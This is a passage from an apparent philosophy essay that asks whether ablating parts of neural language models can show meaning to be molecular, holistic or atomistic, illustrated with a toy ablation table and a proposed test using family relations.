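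The language result shows that removing part of a network can reveal real specialisation, but the divisions found are far too coarse for molecularism. A model that can no longer handle sentences has lost "squirrel" along with everything else, so we can't use the experiment to identify which inferences "squirrel" needs. The differences between models in reasoning and social understanding also suggest that a boundary in one network may not exist in another.

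Removing single units can also mislead, because networks rely on distributed representation. In the two-neuron network that represented a dog, a cat and a fish, each animal's pattern gives a score of 1 for the right answer. The table shows that score after two kinds of removal.

| Animal in the picture | Neuron 1 set to zero | Direction for "cat" removed |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0.07 | 0 |
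| fish | 0.93 | 0.75 |

With neuron 1 set to zero, the network scores a cat higher as a dog (0.18) than as a cat (0.07), while the fish is almost unaffected. Neuron 1 took part in representing all three animals, but a researcher might conclude from this result that it is the cat neuron. Removing the direction for "cat" eliminates the cat, but it also weakens the dog and the fish by a quarter, because the three directions overlap. In a model with thousands of dimensions, any two directions usually overlap much less, so removing one should do less damage to the others. Large interventions can also break the model. Grindrod notes that pushing a feature far enough to get a noticeable effect often makes the model produce nonsense or repeat one word.

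If an ability survives the removal of a part, that part may still have contributed to it. Another component may be able to do the same job, just as Ruth's "dog" sentences still picked out dogs when one of them changed. Researchers can also mistake general damage for the loss of a specialized part. If a model correctly answers 95% of questions about dogs and 60% of questions about wombats, almost any damage might reduce its accuracy more on wombats than on dogs. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms performance on dogs but not wombats, and removing another does the opposite.

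Even a double dissociation could separate bodies of knowledge instead of meanings. Suppose removing part of a model leaves it unable to say what squirrels eat or where they live. It might have lost the concept of a squirrel, or only facts about squirrels. The two cases should differ in how the model uses new information. If the prompt says that Rover is a squirrel, a model that has kept the concept should still infer that Rover is an animal and not a building.

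### Testing for a molecule

Dummett's claim that "father of", "mother of" and "child of" form a local holism is definite enough to make a good test. If he is right, a single small cluster of features should support all three, and removing it should destroy them together while leaving other relations, such as "teacher of", intact. An atomist would expect that a model could lose "mother of" and keep "child of". A strict holist would expect any removal to change every meaning, and could be surprised only by the size of the effects.

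The test would have to use family relations stated in the prompt, such as "Ada is Ben's mother", and ask who Ben's mother's child is. Facts learned in training would be misleading, because models often fail to use them in reverse. The researchers would then need to find a cluster with the same function in other models, with different wordings, and with feature dictionaries of different sizes. Units in separate networks have no common labels, so the researchers would have to identify the cluster by which inferences fail when they remove it. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, but on Lewis's proposal it would be enough if most of the same inferences failed each time.

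A result like this would be the best evidence for molecularism that a network could provide. It would also meet Fodor and Lepore's challenge to say what separates the inferences that matter from the rest, other than how we know them, since belonging to one cluster is less arbitrary than happening on a Tuesday. But an atomist could still explain the result. Perhaps nothing could recognise a democracy without being able to reason about elections and governments, so damage to that reasoning would destroy the concept. The concept might still get its content from democracies themselves and not from that reasoning. Devitt's question about purpose would remain too. A network might keep family words together only because that is an efficient way to store them, so the molecularist would have to show that the inferences in the cluster are also the ones we rely on when we explain people's behaviour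 by what they mean.
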